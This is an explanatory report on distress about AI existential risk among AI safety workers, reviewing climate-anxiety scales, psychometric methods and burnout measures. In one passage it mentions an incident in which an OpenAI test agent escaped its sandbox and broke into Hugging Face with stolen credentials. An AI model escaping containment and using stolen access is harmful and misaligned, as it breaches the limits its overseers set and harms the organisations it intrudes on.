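# Existential risk distress and its effects on judgment among AI safety workers

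## What is existential risk distress, and how could it affect judgment?

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined the term this way in *Existential Risks* (2002), which distinguishes such risks from disasters that humanity could eventually recover from, such as a world war. Existential risk distress is lasting fear, grief, guilt or hopelessness about such a risk, and it is not a diagnosis.

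AI safety workers are people with jobs, grants or training places aimed at reducing severe risks from artificial intelligence. Some do technical research or test AI models for dangerous abilities. Others write policy, campaign, or recruit and train more people, which is known as "field-building". The field is small, with roughly 1,100 full-time workers in 2025 at organisations devoted to the subject, plus an unknown number elsewhere. Its training fellowships expected 2,000 to 2,500 graduates in 2026.

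Distress about AI can be a fitting response to a real danger, but it does not show whether the belief behind it is true. Someone convinced that AI will kill their children would feel the same dread if they were mistaken. *Moral distress* (Brown and Solbakk, 2026), a paper on medical ethics, notes in passing that whether a feared thing really is a threat matters, but has no bearing on whether the person is genuinely afraid. Judging how large the risk is requires looking at the arguments about it.

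### What AI safety workers fear, and why the fear lasts

A central fear in the field is loss of control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines this as one or more general-purpose AI systems coming to operate outside anyone's control, with regaining control extremely costly or impossible. Experts disagree widely about how likely this is because they disagree about what future systems will be able to do, how they will tend to behave and how people will deploy them. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews the available tests and rates the plausibility of such scenarios as weak, but it attributes this to the immaturity of the tests and warns against reading it as a low risk. A frightened worker therefore cannot get a settled answer from an authority about how likely loss of control is.

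People often dread something more specific than extinction. In *Feelings about the end of the world* (2026), Michelle Hutchinson writes that she thinks AI risk is bad because of the value that would be lost over trillions of years, but her feelings are mostly about her son, who might not reach adulthood. One of her friends compares his life to crossing a very high glass bridge. Mostly he looks ahead and everything is normal, but then he looks down. Another person had a couple of months of low mood after AI progressed faster than they expected. Hutchinson suspects that some people feel little because it is hard to grasp something they have never lived through.

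Most fears fade once the danger arrives, goes away or turns out to be nothing. AI risk has no date by which any of these must happen, and laboratory evidence suggests that waiting for a threat of uncertain timing is itself frightening. *Temporal Dynamics of Uncertainty Cause Anxiety and Avoidance* (Holley, Varga and colleagues, 2024) traced part of this effect to the hazard rate, which is the chance that something happens now given that it has not happened yet. Suppose one electric shock will come at one of four moments, each with a 0.25 chance at the start. The hazard rate climbs from 0.25 to 0.33, then 0.5, then 1, because each moment that passes without a shock leaves fewer in which it can come.

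In the experiment, 42 volunteers went through 30-second trials in which the risk of a shock peaked either early or late. During the middle 20 seconds, the chance of a shock at each moment was the same in both conditions, but the hazard rate (the chance of a shock given that none had come yet) was higher in the early-peak condition. Volunteers earned a cent for every second they stayed, but could leave to avoid the shock. In the early-peak condition they were more likely to leave, earned 17.8% less and reported more fear. This was true even in seconds when they judged a shock less likely there than in the late-peak condition.

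These laboratory findings carry over only partly to AI risk. In the learning trials, a shock always came within half a minute, whereas an AI catastrophe may never come. Each year without one is also some evidence that the danger was smaller than it seemed, so the hazard rate need not rise. Still, a threat with no known date plausibly wears on people outside the laboratory too, and they may sometimes act on fear in ways that contradict the probabilities they state.

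AI safety workers spend their working days on the threat they fear. In a 2026 podcast episode from 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice, Luisa Rodriguez said therapists who treat people in the field had told her that many of their clients live in a low-grade state of emergency, follow the news compulsively and feel that they cannot slow down. Her guest Spencer Greenberg, who founded the self-improvement site ClearerThinking.org, argued that the checking keeps the fear going. He described a friend who flies regularly but is terrified of flying, and who boards only after studying the weather. The friend learns only that flying is safe if he checks first. Rodriguez recognised that the parallel is imperfect, because flying is safe and AI may not be. Even so, reading every news item does not make anyone safer. The work also has no natural stopping point. One respondent to a survey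 by Greenberg's team wrote that the need is effectively unlimited, so no amount of work ever feels like enough.

Nobody can move away from a danger that threatens everyone, yet most people do not share the worry. In *Knowing too much alone* (2026), a coach of AI safety workers describes a client trying to tell a friend how work feels, only for the conversation to become a 20-minute lecture on the technical background or skip straight to reassurance. In July 2026 an OpenAI test agent escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and broke into the AI company Hugging Face with stolen credentials. The coach writes that such an incident can feel like proof to people already worried about containment, while life outside the field goes on as before. This evidence is thin because the coach hears from people who have chosen to talk to someone, has a professional interest in the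 subject, and says the post reasons by analogy because no study turned up.

### What distress is not

For two years, a hypothetical policy analyst has cried whenever she imagines her daughter at thirty. She sleeps, works and enjoys her weekends. She has existential risk distress but does not have several other conditions with similar symptoms.

The World Health Organization (WHO), in *Anxiety disorders* (2025), describes anxiety disorders as intense, excessive fear and worry that are hard to control, typically last at least several months and interfere with daily life. For example, a tester of AI models might have worried for eight months about AI, his health, rent and work email, be unable to stop, and have begun to avoid meetings. WHO's *Depression* describes depression as low mood or a loss of pleasure or interest for most of the day, nearly every day, for at least two weeks. An engineer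 who for a month has taken no pleasure in food, friends or coding, and who wakes before dawn feeling worthless, fits that description regardless of his views on AI.

Existential risk distress can be hard to distinguish from a mental disorder. WHO lists a sense of impending doom among the symptoms of anxiety disorders, and hopelessness about the future among those of depression. An AI safety worker may report both as considered opinions. It is also hard to judge whether their worry is excessive when experts disagree about the size of the danger. Loss of control over the worry and disruption of ordinary life are more reliable signs of a disorder than a pessimistic forecast.

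Burnout is a response to chronic work stress, marked by exhaustion, cynicism about the work and a sense of achieving little. WHO's *Burn-out an "occupational phenomenon"* (2019) classes it as a workplace phenomenon, not a medical condition. For example, the organiser of a training fellowship might be worn out by Tuesday, sneer at the applications and doubt that the programme achieves anything, but recover on holiday. He might have burned out in the same way in a job unrelated to existential risk.

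Chronic strain is milder and lasts for years. People with it have trouble resting, setting limits or staying motivated, but they don't have a clinical disorder. For example, a researcher might answer messages at midnight and feel guilty while playing a board game, but still do decent work. Chronic strain appears to be the usual form of trouble among the people Greenberg's team surveyed, who work on high-impact problems.

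Moral distress comes from taking part in something one believes is wrong. For example, an employee of an AI company is convinced that a model needs another month of testing, has no power to delay the release, and writes the launch documents anyway. The ethicist Andrew Jameton coined the term in 1984 for nurses whose institutions kept them from doing what they knew to be right. His definition requires that the person has already reached a moral verdict. *Moral trauma, moral distress, moral injury, and moral injury disorder* (2025) uses this requirement to distinguish moral distress from moral uncertainty, such as that of someone who cannot decide whether to join the company at all. Brown and Solbakk would widen the term to any felt conflict between "I must" and "I can't", even where no institution is to blame. That has some appeal for nursing, but in AI safety it would include almost everyone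 who feels bound to prevent a catastrophe and doubts that they can, so the term would no longer distinguish the employee who writes the launch documents.

These states can overlap in one person, and distress that begins as a reaction to the news can become a disorder. *Ecological Grief as a Response to Environmental Change* (2021), a review of reactions to environmental loss, describes anxiety about climate change as adaptive but adds that severe and debilitating worry may lead to an anxiety disorder.

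### When fear is useful

The fullest account of anxiety as a reasonable reaction to a large shared danger comes from work on the environment. In *Eco-anxiety*, Kurth and Pihkala (2022) distinguish existential anxiety about the enormity of the threat, social anxiety about how others will see one's concern, and practical anxiety about a new or difficult choice. AI safety workers can experience all three: dread for a child, fear of sounding like a crank to their family, and worry over whether to have children now or wait. Kurth and Pihkala think practical anxiety is the most valuable because it alerts people to a problem and prompts them to gather information and deliberate. They cite experiments in which anti-anxiety drugs weakened this effect, which suggests that the unpleasant feeling itself helps to produce it. They also say that high levels of anxiety can cause burnout, or apathy in people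 who try to escape the feeling.

The term "anxiety" is disputed. *Eco-anxiety or simply eco-worry* (2025), a Spanish study, argues that it makes a functional reaction look like an illness and turns a political problem into a private one. The objection has force, but choosing a different word doesn't settle how much fear is useful, and fear that is proportionate to a danger may still be more than anyone can use. Hutchinson compares looking at the danger to staring at the sun, whose brightness can be measured without going blind.

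### How distress and judgment could be linked

The usual measure of belief in this field is p(doom), a person's stated probability that AI will cause extinction or a comparable catastrophe. If a survey found that workers with a higher p(doom) were also more distressed, the correlation could have several explanations.

Distress might raise a worker's estimate of the risk. According to *From Uncertainty to Anxiety* (2020), a review of experiments, uncertainty about a coming event can disrupt how people prepare for it and lead them to overestimate how likely and how severe the threat is. Distress could also lower the estimate, since Kurth and Pihkala describe people who escape the discomfort through disengagement or denial. An estimate raised by fear isn't necessarily too high, because someone whose estimate started too low may end up closer to the truth.

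Alternatively, the risk estimate might cause the distress. Hutchinson describes reading AI 2027, a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress, and ending up in tears. In her accounts, her belief changed first and her mood followed, although people don't always report that order reliably.

A worrying temperament might produce both distress and a high p(doom), without either causing the other. Greenberg says he has always looked for things that could go wrong. *The Relationship Between Uncertainty and Affect* (2019) includes a model of clinical anxiety in which anxious people expect future threats to be more likely and more harmful. If such people are also drawn to AI safety, workers in the field will look anxious for reasons unrelated to their work. This would be a selection effect, a pattern that arises from who enters, stays in or speaks for a group rather than from what happens to its members.

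These can all operate at once and reinforce each other. For example, someone frightened by a high estimate of the risk may read more news about it, which raises their estimate further.

Stress could also do harm without changing anyone's p(doom). Imagine two researchers who both say 20%. One sleeps well and keeps to a two-year plan, while the other drops a similar plan for whatever can ship this month, takes on every urgent request and resigns in the spring. A study of their risk estimates would find no difference. Detecting this kind of harm requires studying decisions and careers. Career studies often measure turnover intention instead of actual departures, by asking people whether they are considering leaving, though many who say yes will stay.

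### Three kinds of evidence

Direct studies of AI safety workers are the most relevant, but they are few and small. They can show what kinds of strain respondents report. They are poor evidence of causes, because most collect all their data at one time, and people with more complaints may be more likely to respond.

Such a questionnaire mostly yields correlations. A correlation measures how closely two quantities rise and fall together, on a scale from −1 through 0 (no straight-line relationship) to +1. By itself, it cannot show whether one causes the other or some third thing causes both. Kurth and Pihkala complain that climate researchers write about the "effects" of emotions based only on correlations. A correlation is one kind of effect size, which is a measure of how large a difference or relationship is, in units that make different studies comparable. Another kind is the gap between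 two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of scores, where by convention 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large.

There are far more studies of comparable groups. Many concern climate distress, which covers the full range of painful emotions about climate change, or climate anxiety, the fear and worry within it, which some scales count only when it impairs daily life. Others follow activists or health workers. These studies show what happens to people under similar pressures, though how similar is always uncertain. Most people with climate distress, for example, do not work on the climate for a living. Comparison groups can also show how much of the strain comes from the job. A commenter in a 2026 forum discussion, *Mental health challenges in the AI safety ecosystem seem*, says that early-career academics, who are also young, ambitious and bad at limiting their hours, report much the same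 strain. If so, some of what looks like fear of extinction may be ordinary career pressure.

Some studies of other populations are randomised trials, in which researchers assign people by chance to a treatment or a comparison group. Random assignment tends to spread people who worry more evenly across both groups, so if one group does clearly better afterwards, the treatment is the likely reason.

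Laboratory findings on emotion and stress are strongest as evidence of cause, because the experimenters control what changes. Holley and colleagues set the shock schedule themselves, so they could conclude that it drove the avoidance. But fear of a mild, certain harm within 30 seconds is very different from what someone might feel after a decade of working on a disputed catastrophe. An effect on a volunteer's guess or gamble may shrink or vanish in an expert who has weeks to think and colleagues to argue with.

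Researchers can combine many studies of one question in a meta-analysis, which averages their effect sizes and usually gives more weight to the more precise studies. Averaging does not correct a flaw that all the studies share, so a meta-analysis of correlational studies still measures only a correlation.

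## How is distress about climate change measured, and what do the scores predict?

Psychologists have measured distress about climate change far more often than distress about AI, so anyone surveying AI safety workers will probably start from the climate questionnaires. Nearly all the evidence comes from students and the general public, mostly in Western countries. The questionnaires also count different things as distress, which affects how common it looks and what it seems to predict.

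### Building a scale

A scale is a list of statements, called items, that people rate. Researchers average the ratings into a score. Clayton and Karazsia (2020) built the Climate Change Anxiety Scale, the one climate researchers use most, in *Development and validation of a measure of climate change anxiety*. They read research papers and blogs in which people described uncontrollable crying, feeling sick or feeling paralysed, but they adapted most of the items from two existing questionnaires. One covers rumination, which means going over one's own feelings again and again, and the other covers how much a condition disrupts ordinary life.

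The final scale has 13 items, which people rate from 1 ("never") to 5 ("almost always"). Eight cover what Clayton and Karazsia call cognitive-emotional impairment, such as losing sleep or concentration over climate change, having nightmares or crying about it, and wondering why one can't handle it better. The other five cover functional impairment, such as struggling to have fun with family and friends, failing to get work done, or being told by friends that one thinks about climate change too much.

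This grouping came from a factor analysis, a technique that finds sets of items whose ratings rise and fall together. Clayton and Karazsia gave a longer list of items to 197 Americans on Mechanical Turk, an Amazon site where people do small tasks for pay. An item's "loading" shows how closely it follows a factor, with 0 meaning not at all. The nightmare item loaded 0.82 on the cognitive-emotional factor and 0.03 on the functional one. The item about having fun with family and friends loaded −0.03 on the cognitive-emotional factor and 0.91 on the functional one. Clayton and Karazsia left two further factors out of the climate anxiety score: personal experience of climate change, and green behaviour such as recycling.

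The same four factors fitted a second sample of 199 people reasonably well. Later results have been less consistent. In *A Psychometric Evaluation of the Climate Change Anxiety Scale*, Feather and Williams gave the 13 items to 401 Australians and New Zealanders. Neither a one-factor nor a two-factor model met the standards for good fit that they had set in advance. *Factor Structure of the Climate Change Anxiety Scale* pooled the individual answers of 10,939 people from 17 studies and found three factors: functional impairment, intrusive thoughts and worries, and reflection on one's own climate anxiety. Reflection may be a healthy way to engage with worry. If so, the scale counts some healthy coping as anxiety, such as writing down thoughts about climate change in order to understand them.

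A useful scale also has to be reliable, meaning it gives consistent results. The usual measure is Cronbach's alpha, which in its simplest form is kr / (1 + (k − 1)r), where k is the number of items and r is the average correlation between pairs of them. Thirteen items with an average correlation of 0.5 give 6.5 / 7, or about 0.93, while three items with the same average correlation give 0.75. Clayton and Karazsia found very high alphas of 0.96 for the cognitive-emotional items and 0.93 for the functional ones. But a high alpha shows only that people answer the items consistently, and eight near-copies of one question would also produce one. Feather and Williams also tested whether scores were stable over time by repeating the survey six weeks later, and the two sets of scores correlated at 0.87.

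It is harder to show that a scale measures what it is supposed to measure. A climate anxiety scale should correlate with general anxiety, but not so closely that it adds nothing. In Clayton and Karazsia's first sample, the two parts of their scale correlated at 0.60 and 0.56 with a short measure of general anxiety and depression. Feather and Williams found a weaker correlation with general anxiety, 0.37. *Climate change anxiety in the scientific community*, a study of Chilean academics who work on climate change, found 0.47. So people who are more anxious in general also tend to score higher on climate anxiety, but the two are far from identical, even among climate researchers.

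### People who worry and still function

The hypothetical policy analyst described earlier cries about her daughter's future but otherwise lives normally. If her fear were about the climate, she might rate the crying item 4 ("often") and the other twelve items 1 ("never"). Her score would be 16 / 13, or about 1.23 on a scale that starts at 1, which would indicate hardly any distress.

Clayton and Karazsia designed the scale this way to separate worry from a more serious effect on someone's life, and they say it is not a clinical assessment. They asked people separately how strongly they felt eleven negative emotions about climate change, such as sadness, guilt and helplessness. These emotions were more common than impairment, with an average rating of 2.30, against 1.75 for the cognitive-emotional items. People with stronger negative emotions also reported somewhat more green behaviour, while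 people with more impairment did not. Feather and Williams found a correlation of only 0.36 between the 13-item score and agreement with the statement "I am deeply concerned about climate change", so many deeply concerned people evidently get low scores.

A low average on this scale therefore doesn't show that a group is untroubled. *Examining the relationship between climate concern, climate anxiety and climate action*, a UK survey, used a six-item version without the questions on nightmares and crying. The average was 1.74, and 37% of respondents answered "never" to all six items. The survey classed anyone who averaged above "rarely" as having high climate anxiety, which is a low cutoff. Clayton and Karazsia used the middle of the scale as their cutoff instead. In their first two samples, 26–27% of people scored above it on functional impairment and 17–19% on cognitive-emotional impairment,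 which they took as a sign that climate change was starting to affect mental health.

Those last percentages may be too high. Someone who clicks at random through a scale from 1 to 5 will average about 3, the midpoint. When symptoms are rare, a few careless respondents can make up a large share of the apparent cases. Clayton and Karazsia's first study removed people who finished in under 90 seconds, but that would not catch careless respondents who took longer.

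### Two other scales

The Hogg Eco-Anxiety Scale also has 13 items, but it covers environmental problems in general and was inspired by a common screening questionnaire for generalised anxiety. Its four groups of items cover anxious feelings, rumination, effects on behaviour, and anxiety about one's own impact on the planet. Researchers can score the groups separately, so the policy analyst could score high on feelings and low on effects on behaviour, a difference that a single average would again hide.

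The Climate Change Worry Scale is narrower. Its ten items are about worried thoughts and form a single factor. Alan Stewart, the psychologist who devised it, treated worry as something that happens mainly in thought, while anxiety also involves bodily sensations. *Reliability generalization meta-analysis of the Climate Change Worry Scale* (2025) combined 40 alpha values from 37 papers and got 0.93, which indicates very high internal consistency. The score alone wouldn't show whether someone can still work, because the analyst would probably score well above the minimum and so might a colleague who worries just as often but can no longer work.

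The impairment scale suits a foundation that wants to know how many people need help. Researchers studying whether fear affects forecasts should measure the fear itself, including in people it doesn't impair. Much of the research on climate distress uses the impairment scale for both purposes.

### What reviewers think of the scales

*A COSMIN systematic review of the psychometric properties of instruments* (Ramsay, Williams and colleagues, 2025) assessed seven measures of climate distress across 44 studies. COSMIN is a set of standards for judging health questionnaires. Of the 44 studies, 29 tested the Climate Change Anxiety Scale, so there was little evidence on most of the other measures. The reviewers found no measure clearly best.

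Their main complaint was about content validity, which is whether the items cover what matters about the experience and leave out what doesn't. COSMIN treats this as the most important property of a questionnaire. To achieve it, researchers should ask people from the target group about their experience, write items from what they hear, and test whether others understand the items as intended. Only the Hungarian Eco-Anxiety Questionnaire had items drawn from data collected from people, and only one study had examined it. The other questionnaires were based mainly on earlier research, existing questionnaires or theories of emotion. None had been tested in interviews.

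The verdict is harsh partly because COSMIN's overall mark is the lowest mark given on any point. A team can choose sensible items from the literature and still be rated "inadequate" because it interviewed no one. But the lack of interviews matters for new groups. If nobody asked worried people what their worry is like, the items may reflect what psychologists expect anxiety to look like.

Samarawickrama, Richmond and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing eco-anxiety across the lifespan*, reviewed 67 articles on 12 scales and made firmer recommendations. They judged the Hogg scale the most robust for eco-anxiety. For climate anxiety, they preferred one subscale of the Inventory of Climate Emotions, a broader questionnaire that Ramsay and colleagues had not assessed. They too found that the scales captured too little of the experience and that developers had often not been thorough enough. The Hogg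 scale is therefore the most robust of a flawed set, and it is not the most popular.

### Different symptoms, similar scores

*Limited consensus on what climate anxiety is* (2025) examined whether different climate anxiety scales measure the same thing. It found 57 different symptoms in the 119 items of 12 scales. It then compared the scales using the Jaccard index, which is the number of symptoms two scales share divided by the number of different symptoms they cover between them.

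Suppose one scale covers 8 symptoms and another covers 10, with 3 in common. Together they cover 8 + 10 − 3 = 15 different symptoms, so the index is 3 / 15, or 0.2. The index ranges from 0 for scales with no symptoms in common to 1 for scales with identical symptoms. The average overlap between the 12 real scales was very low.

Low overlap between scales is common in psychology, though not in every field. Wall and Lee (2022) sorted the 313 items of 13 general anxiety scales into 60 categories and found generally low overlap. Questionnaires for adult depression overlap more. *Observer-Independent Assessment of Content Overlap in Mental Health Questionnaires*, which used a language model to group the items, found an average index of 0.57 for them, against 0.34 for questionnaires on the risk of psychosis. Part of the disagreement about climate anxiety may therefore come from the vagueness of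 "anxiety".

People tend to score similarly on different climate anxiety scales. *Examining Content Representation and Convergence of Climate Anxiety Measures* gave six scales to 143 students and 305 members of the public. The scores correlated strongly and fitted a single factor. *Toward a unified understanding of climate anxiety*, with 1,003 participants, likewise found that the Climate Change Anxiety Scale and the Hogg scale seem to measure one overarching thing, which was related to neuroticism (a general tendency towards negative emotions) but distinct from it.

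Both findings can be true because the Jaccard index measures how much two scales' symptom lists overlap, while a correlation measures whether people who score high on one scale also tend to score high on the other. For example, one questionnaire about colds might list a runny nose and a sore throat, and another a cough and a fever. They share no symptoms, so their index is 0, but people with colds will score higher than healthy people on both. Similarly, people who lose sleep over climate change may also feel tense about it, even if each scale covers only one of these symptoms.

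Scores from different scales aren't interchangeable, even when the scales rank people similarly. A scale full of rare symptoms, such as nightmares, will give a lower average and fewer apparent cases than one about worried thoughts. If a treatment improved sleep and nothing else, only the scales with questions about sleep would show the improvement.

The strong correlations between the scales may also weaken among people who work on a threat. In the general public, many people hardly care about climate change and score near the bottom of every scale, which raises the correlations. Without those people, everyone left in the sample is worried. Only some of them will have trouble working, so a worry scale and an impairment scale could rank them quite differently. Nearly every AI safety worker takes the danger seriously, so a survey of the field would have this problem.

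### How many young people say it affects their lives?

The best-known figure on climate distress comes from a 2021 survey by Hickman and colleagues of 10,000 people aged 16 to 25 in ten countries. Ramsay and colleagues report that 45% said worries about climate change harmed their daily functioning. The share was 28% in the UK, 66% in Nigeria and 74% in the Philippines. In the same survey, 84% were at least moderately worried. A scale that measures only impairment would therefore miss at least 39% of respondents, who were worried but reported no such harm.

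The 45% figure combines everyone who reported some negative effect, from people who occasionally lose an evening to bad news to people who have stopped going to class. Respondents also had to judge for themselves whether climate change was the cause. A student who sleeps badly before exams and also worries about the climate may blame either one. Clayton and Karazsia's items have the same weakness because they also name climate change as the cause of the problem.

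National figures were as far apart as 28% and 74%, so a different ten countries could also have produced a very different total. The survey supports the claim that many young people, especially in some countries more exposed to climate change, believe climate change is already affecting their daily lives. It does not show that 45% of young people have a disabling condition, and it covers nobody over 25.

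In the UK survey, 37% of respondents answered "never" to all six items, so 63% reported at least one kind of impairment from climate change at least rarely. The average score, however, was below "rarely". Researchers could truthfully emphasize either result, and anyone who reports the share of AI safety workers who are distressed will also have to choose how to count them.

### Wellbeing

In this research, a score that "predicts" something usually only correlates with it in a survey. In *A meta-analysis on the relationship between climate anxiety and wellbeing*, Gago, Sargisson and Milfont combined 25 studies that used the Climate Change Anxiety Scale, with 15,944 participants in total. The average correlation between climate anxiety and wellbeing was −0.296, so people with higher climate anxiety tended to have lower wellbeing.

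This relationship is real but limited. The square of the correlation is about 0.09, so differences in climate anxiety statistically account for roughly 9% of the differences in wellbeing. The correlations also varied widely across studies, from −0.66 to 0.09. Gago and colleagues estimated that the correlation in a new study would most likely fall between −0.54 and 0.11. In a survey of an unusual group such as AI safety workers, it could fall almost anywhere in that range.

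Some of the correlation may come from overlap between the questionnaires. The Climate Change Anxiety Scale has items on lost sleep, poor concentration and crying, and questionnaires for depression and anxiety have similar ones, so someone who sleeps badly can score higher on both. Gago and colleagues excluded wellbeing measures specific to the climate, which removes the most obvious duplication but not this kind. The correlation was also stronger with measures of symptoms than with measures such as life satisfaction, as one would expect if shared symptoms inflate it.

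A broader meta-analysis, published by Clara Kühner and colleagues in 2025, also found that climate anxiety went with poorer wellbeing, even after they allowed for general anxiety. Dunne (2025), in *What is 'climate anxiety'?*, reports that it combined 94 studies of about 170,000 people in 27 countries. Kühner's team counted any anxiety or worry about climate change, whether or not it impaired people. People who regularly deal with information about climate change, such as climate scientists and journalists, also tended to be more anxious about it. They are the nearest parallel to AI safety workers in these data, although people who are already anxious may also choose such jobs.

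Other reviews give reasons for caution. *A Systematic Review of Climate Emotions and Mental Health in Adults* (Pitt, Norris and Pecl, 2023) found a link between climate emotions and poorer mental health in 30 of 36 studies, but rated 19 of the 36 as lower quality. *Association between climate change awareness-related psychological distress and mental health* (Peuskens, Detraux and colleagues, 2026) included only studies that measured some impairment. It found weak to moderate correlations overall and more climate distress in people with more severe mental health problems. Finding the link repeatedly does little to show whether climate distress makes people ill or people who are already ill find the climate more distressing.

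### Action

According to Dunne, Kühner's team found that people with more climate anxiety were also more likely to save energy at home, take part in activism and support climate policies. Kühner calls climate anxiety "a double-edged sword" because it is associated with both strain and action.

Clayton and Karazsia, by contrast, had found correlations of almost zero between their scale and green behaviour. The definition of anxiety probably explains part of the difference, since Kühner's team counted ordinary worry as anxiety. The kind of behaviour could matter too, because political action may take more alarm than household habits do. Clayton and Karazsia asked about habits such as recycling and turning off lights, which people can keep up for many reasons. *Toward a unified understanding of climate anxiety* found that climate anxiety correlated strongly with political participation but only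 weakly with people's confidence that they can cut their own emissions.

Some apparent links with action are circular. *Climate anxiety, pro-environmental behavior, and perceived barriers in university students*, a July 2026 analysis of US students, found that the "behavioural engagement" part of the scale predicted green behaviour well, while the two impairment parts had weaker links that depended on the statistical model. But Clayton and Karazsia kept the behavioural engagement items out of the anxiety score, and those items include recycling and trying to reduce one's contribution to climate change. People who report green behaviour on one questionnaire are likely to report it on another, and a claim that "climate anxiety predicts action" could rest entirely on this overlap.

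The type of emotion may matter more than the amount. Saalwirth (2026), in *Motivated by worry, burdened by hopelessness*, surveyed German adults in two studies, with 339 and 313 participants. Worry was associated with more green behaviour but not with wellbeing, while hopelessness was associated with lower wellbeing and life satisfaction but not with behaviour. If this holds more widely, distress will appear both harmful and motivating on a scale that mixes the two, even though the two results come from different people or from different feelings in the same person. The distinction would also be worth measuring in AI safety workers, because someone who thinks catastrophe is likely could be very worried, hopeless or both.

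Very strong anxiety might also stop people from acting. In a sample of 1,205 Dutch adults, *When climate anxiety motivates versus paralyzes* found that a curve like an upside-down U described the relationship between climate anxiety and green behaviour better than a straight line. Green behaviour increased with anxiety at first, then by less and less. This repeats an earlier finding, but the statistical test shows only that the curve bends downwards, which can happen if action levels off without ever falling. Few people in the general public have very high scores, so the part of the curve that would show paralysis usually rests on the fewest people. *Toward a unified understanding of climate anxiety* found no link between climate anxiety and fatigue with the subject, and concluded that high anxiety goes with mild activation instead of paralysis.

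### Why a single survey can't show what distress does

Most of these studies are cross-sectional, meaning that they question each person once, including 61 of the 64 general-population studies that Peuskens and colleagues found. As with distress and p(doom), the direction of causation is unclear. Anxiety may drive people into activism, activism may make them anxious, or a strong concern for nature may lead to both. *A longitudinal mixed methods investigation into young people’s collective environmental action*, a November 2026 study, lists burnout and social backlash among the possible downsides of activism, so activism could plausibly cause distress.

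Opposite effects can also cancel out. Imagine 100 people who become equally frightened. Fifty start campaigning, and the other fifty stop reading the news and drop their volunteering. The average level of action may not change. A survey would then find no correlation between fear and action, even though fear had changed what everyone did.

Selection effects make these surveys even harder to interpret. If a campaign group loses its most distressed members, a survey of those who remain might seem to show that activism protects mental health. A survey of current AI safety workers has the same problem because it excludes anyone who has quit because of dread.

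Following people over time helps show whether distress leads to campaigning. If someone's distress rises in March and their campaigning rises in June, the campaigning in June can't have caused the distress in March. A third factor, such as a frightening report in February, could still have caused both. Comparing people with their own earlier answers removes the effect of stable differences between them, such as a lifelong tendency to worry.

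Clayton and Karazsia randomly assigned 217 people to read either an encouraging paragraph about solutions to climate change or a bleak one about its dangers. Surprisingly, those who read the encouraging paragraph scored higher on cognitive-emotional impairment, a measure of climate anxiety, with an average of 1.97 against 1.67. There was no effect on functional impairment. The difference was small and appeared in only one of several outcomes, so it could easily be due to chance. Clayton and Karazsia suspect that hope makes people more willing to think about the problem, while bleakness makes them avoid it. If they are right, some low scores come from people who avoid the subject, and a rising score can mean that someone has started to think about it.

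### A scale for people who work on the threat

Replacing "climate change" with "AI" in the 13 items would not give a good scale for AI safety workers, because several items would measure their job rather than their distress. If a researcher spends fifty hours a week on loss of control, her friends may well say she thinks about it too much, and she may write down her thoughts about it as part of her job. The items would need to separate deliberate thinking from unwanted thoughts that come up outside work and are hard to stop. One way would be to ask about particular situations, such as reading a new safety report at work, talking to family or lying in bed. *Developing and evaluating a situated psychometric instrument for assessing climate anxiety* (2026) takes roughly this approach to climate change. Its scores correlated at only 0.26 with general anxiety.

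The functional items only detect distress that makes people do less, but a frightened AI safety worker may do far too much. Someone who works every weekend because stopping feels unforgivable would truthfully answer that worry never stops him from finishing his work. He would get the lowest possible score on that item despite having the chronic strain that an employer should want to know about. A scale for this group should include questions about rest, guilt over time off and difficulty setting limits. It should cover both the quality of decisions and the amount of work done, though people are poor judges of their own decisions and some outside check would be better.

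A scale for distress about AI risk should cover grief, guilt and hopelessness as well as fear, and score them separately, because the results for worry and hopelessness differed so much in Saalwirth's studies. The hopelessness items need especially careful wording, because "I expect things to go badly" is a forecast that a cheerful person can agree with, while "I can't see the point of trying" is closer to a symptom. If a scale mixes feelings with forecasts, people with a high p(doom) will score as more distressed by definition, and any finding that distress goes with a high p(doom) will be uninformative. Researchers should ask for p(doom) in a separate question.

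To distinguish fear of AI from the effects of an ordinary bad job, the same survey would also need to measure general anxiety and burnout, and ideally include a comparison group such as early-career academics. The questions should come from interviews with AI safety workers, including those who feel fine, and then be tested by asking others to explain what they take each one to mean. Most of the climate teams skipped both the interviews and the testing.

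The small size of the field is a practical obstacle. Clayton and Karazsia followed the rule that about 200 people are enough for most factor analyses. By that rule, finding the factors in one sample and checking them in another would take about 400 people, more than a third of the full-time workers at dedicated organisations. Researchers could include trainees to reach that number, but trainees have spent less time dealing with the threat and may answer differently. A job title and a city can be enough to identify someone in so small a field, and people who depend on a few funders may not admit on a form that they are struggling. An independent team would therefore have to hold the answers, and it would need permission to contact respondents again after they leave.

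## Why do activists burn out?

Activists, human rights workers and climate scientists resemble AI safety workers more closely than most respondents to climate questionnaires do, because they spend much of their lives working on a large danger or injustice. Research on activists mostly concerns burnout, which psychologists have studied for decades and measure with a standard questionnaire, although they still disagree about what counts as a case.

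### How researchers measure burnout

Christina Maslach and Susan Jackson created the Maslach Burnout Inventory in 1981. In the version for caring professions, people rate 22 items by frequency, from 0 ("never") to 6 ("every day"). It gives three separate scores, which *The Complex Relationship Between Veterinarian Mental Health and Client Satisfaction* defines. Emotional exhaustion (nine items, 0 to 54) means feeling overextended by the work. Depersonalisation (five items, 0 to 30) means an unfeeling, impersonal response to the people one serves. Personal accomplishment (eight items, 0 to 48) means feeling competent and successful, so a low score is the worrying one.

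Researchers can add up the three scores, but most keep them separate because an exhausted doctor who is proud of her work has a different problem from a rested one who has stopped caring about patients. The inventory also has versions for other occupations. AI safety researchers rarely have patients or clients, so for them the closest equivalent to depersonalisation is cynicism about the work itself.

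There is no agreed score at which burnout begins. *Emotion Regulation Strategies, Workload Conditions, and Burnout in Healthcare Residents* sets the cutoff for high exhaustion at 27, while *The Relationship between Burnout and Intention to Leave Work among Midwives* sets it at about 30, so a score of 28 is high in the first paper but moderate in the second. *Resilience and burnout status among nurses working in oncology* divides the possible range into thirds, which ignores how people with a given score are doing.

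Researchers also combine the scores differently, so a reported burnout rate means little unless the reader knows which rule was used. *The Impact of COVID-19 on Burnout, Psychological Well-being, and Work Satisfaction*, a study of trainee psychiatrists in Ireland, counted people as burned out if they passed the cut-off for either exhaustion or depersonalisation. Suppose 40% of an organisation's staff pass the first, 30% pass the second and 20% pass both. Half the staff would count as burned out under the Irish rule, but only a fifth would under a rule that requires both.

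### Is burnout different from depression?

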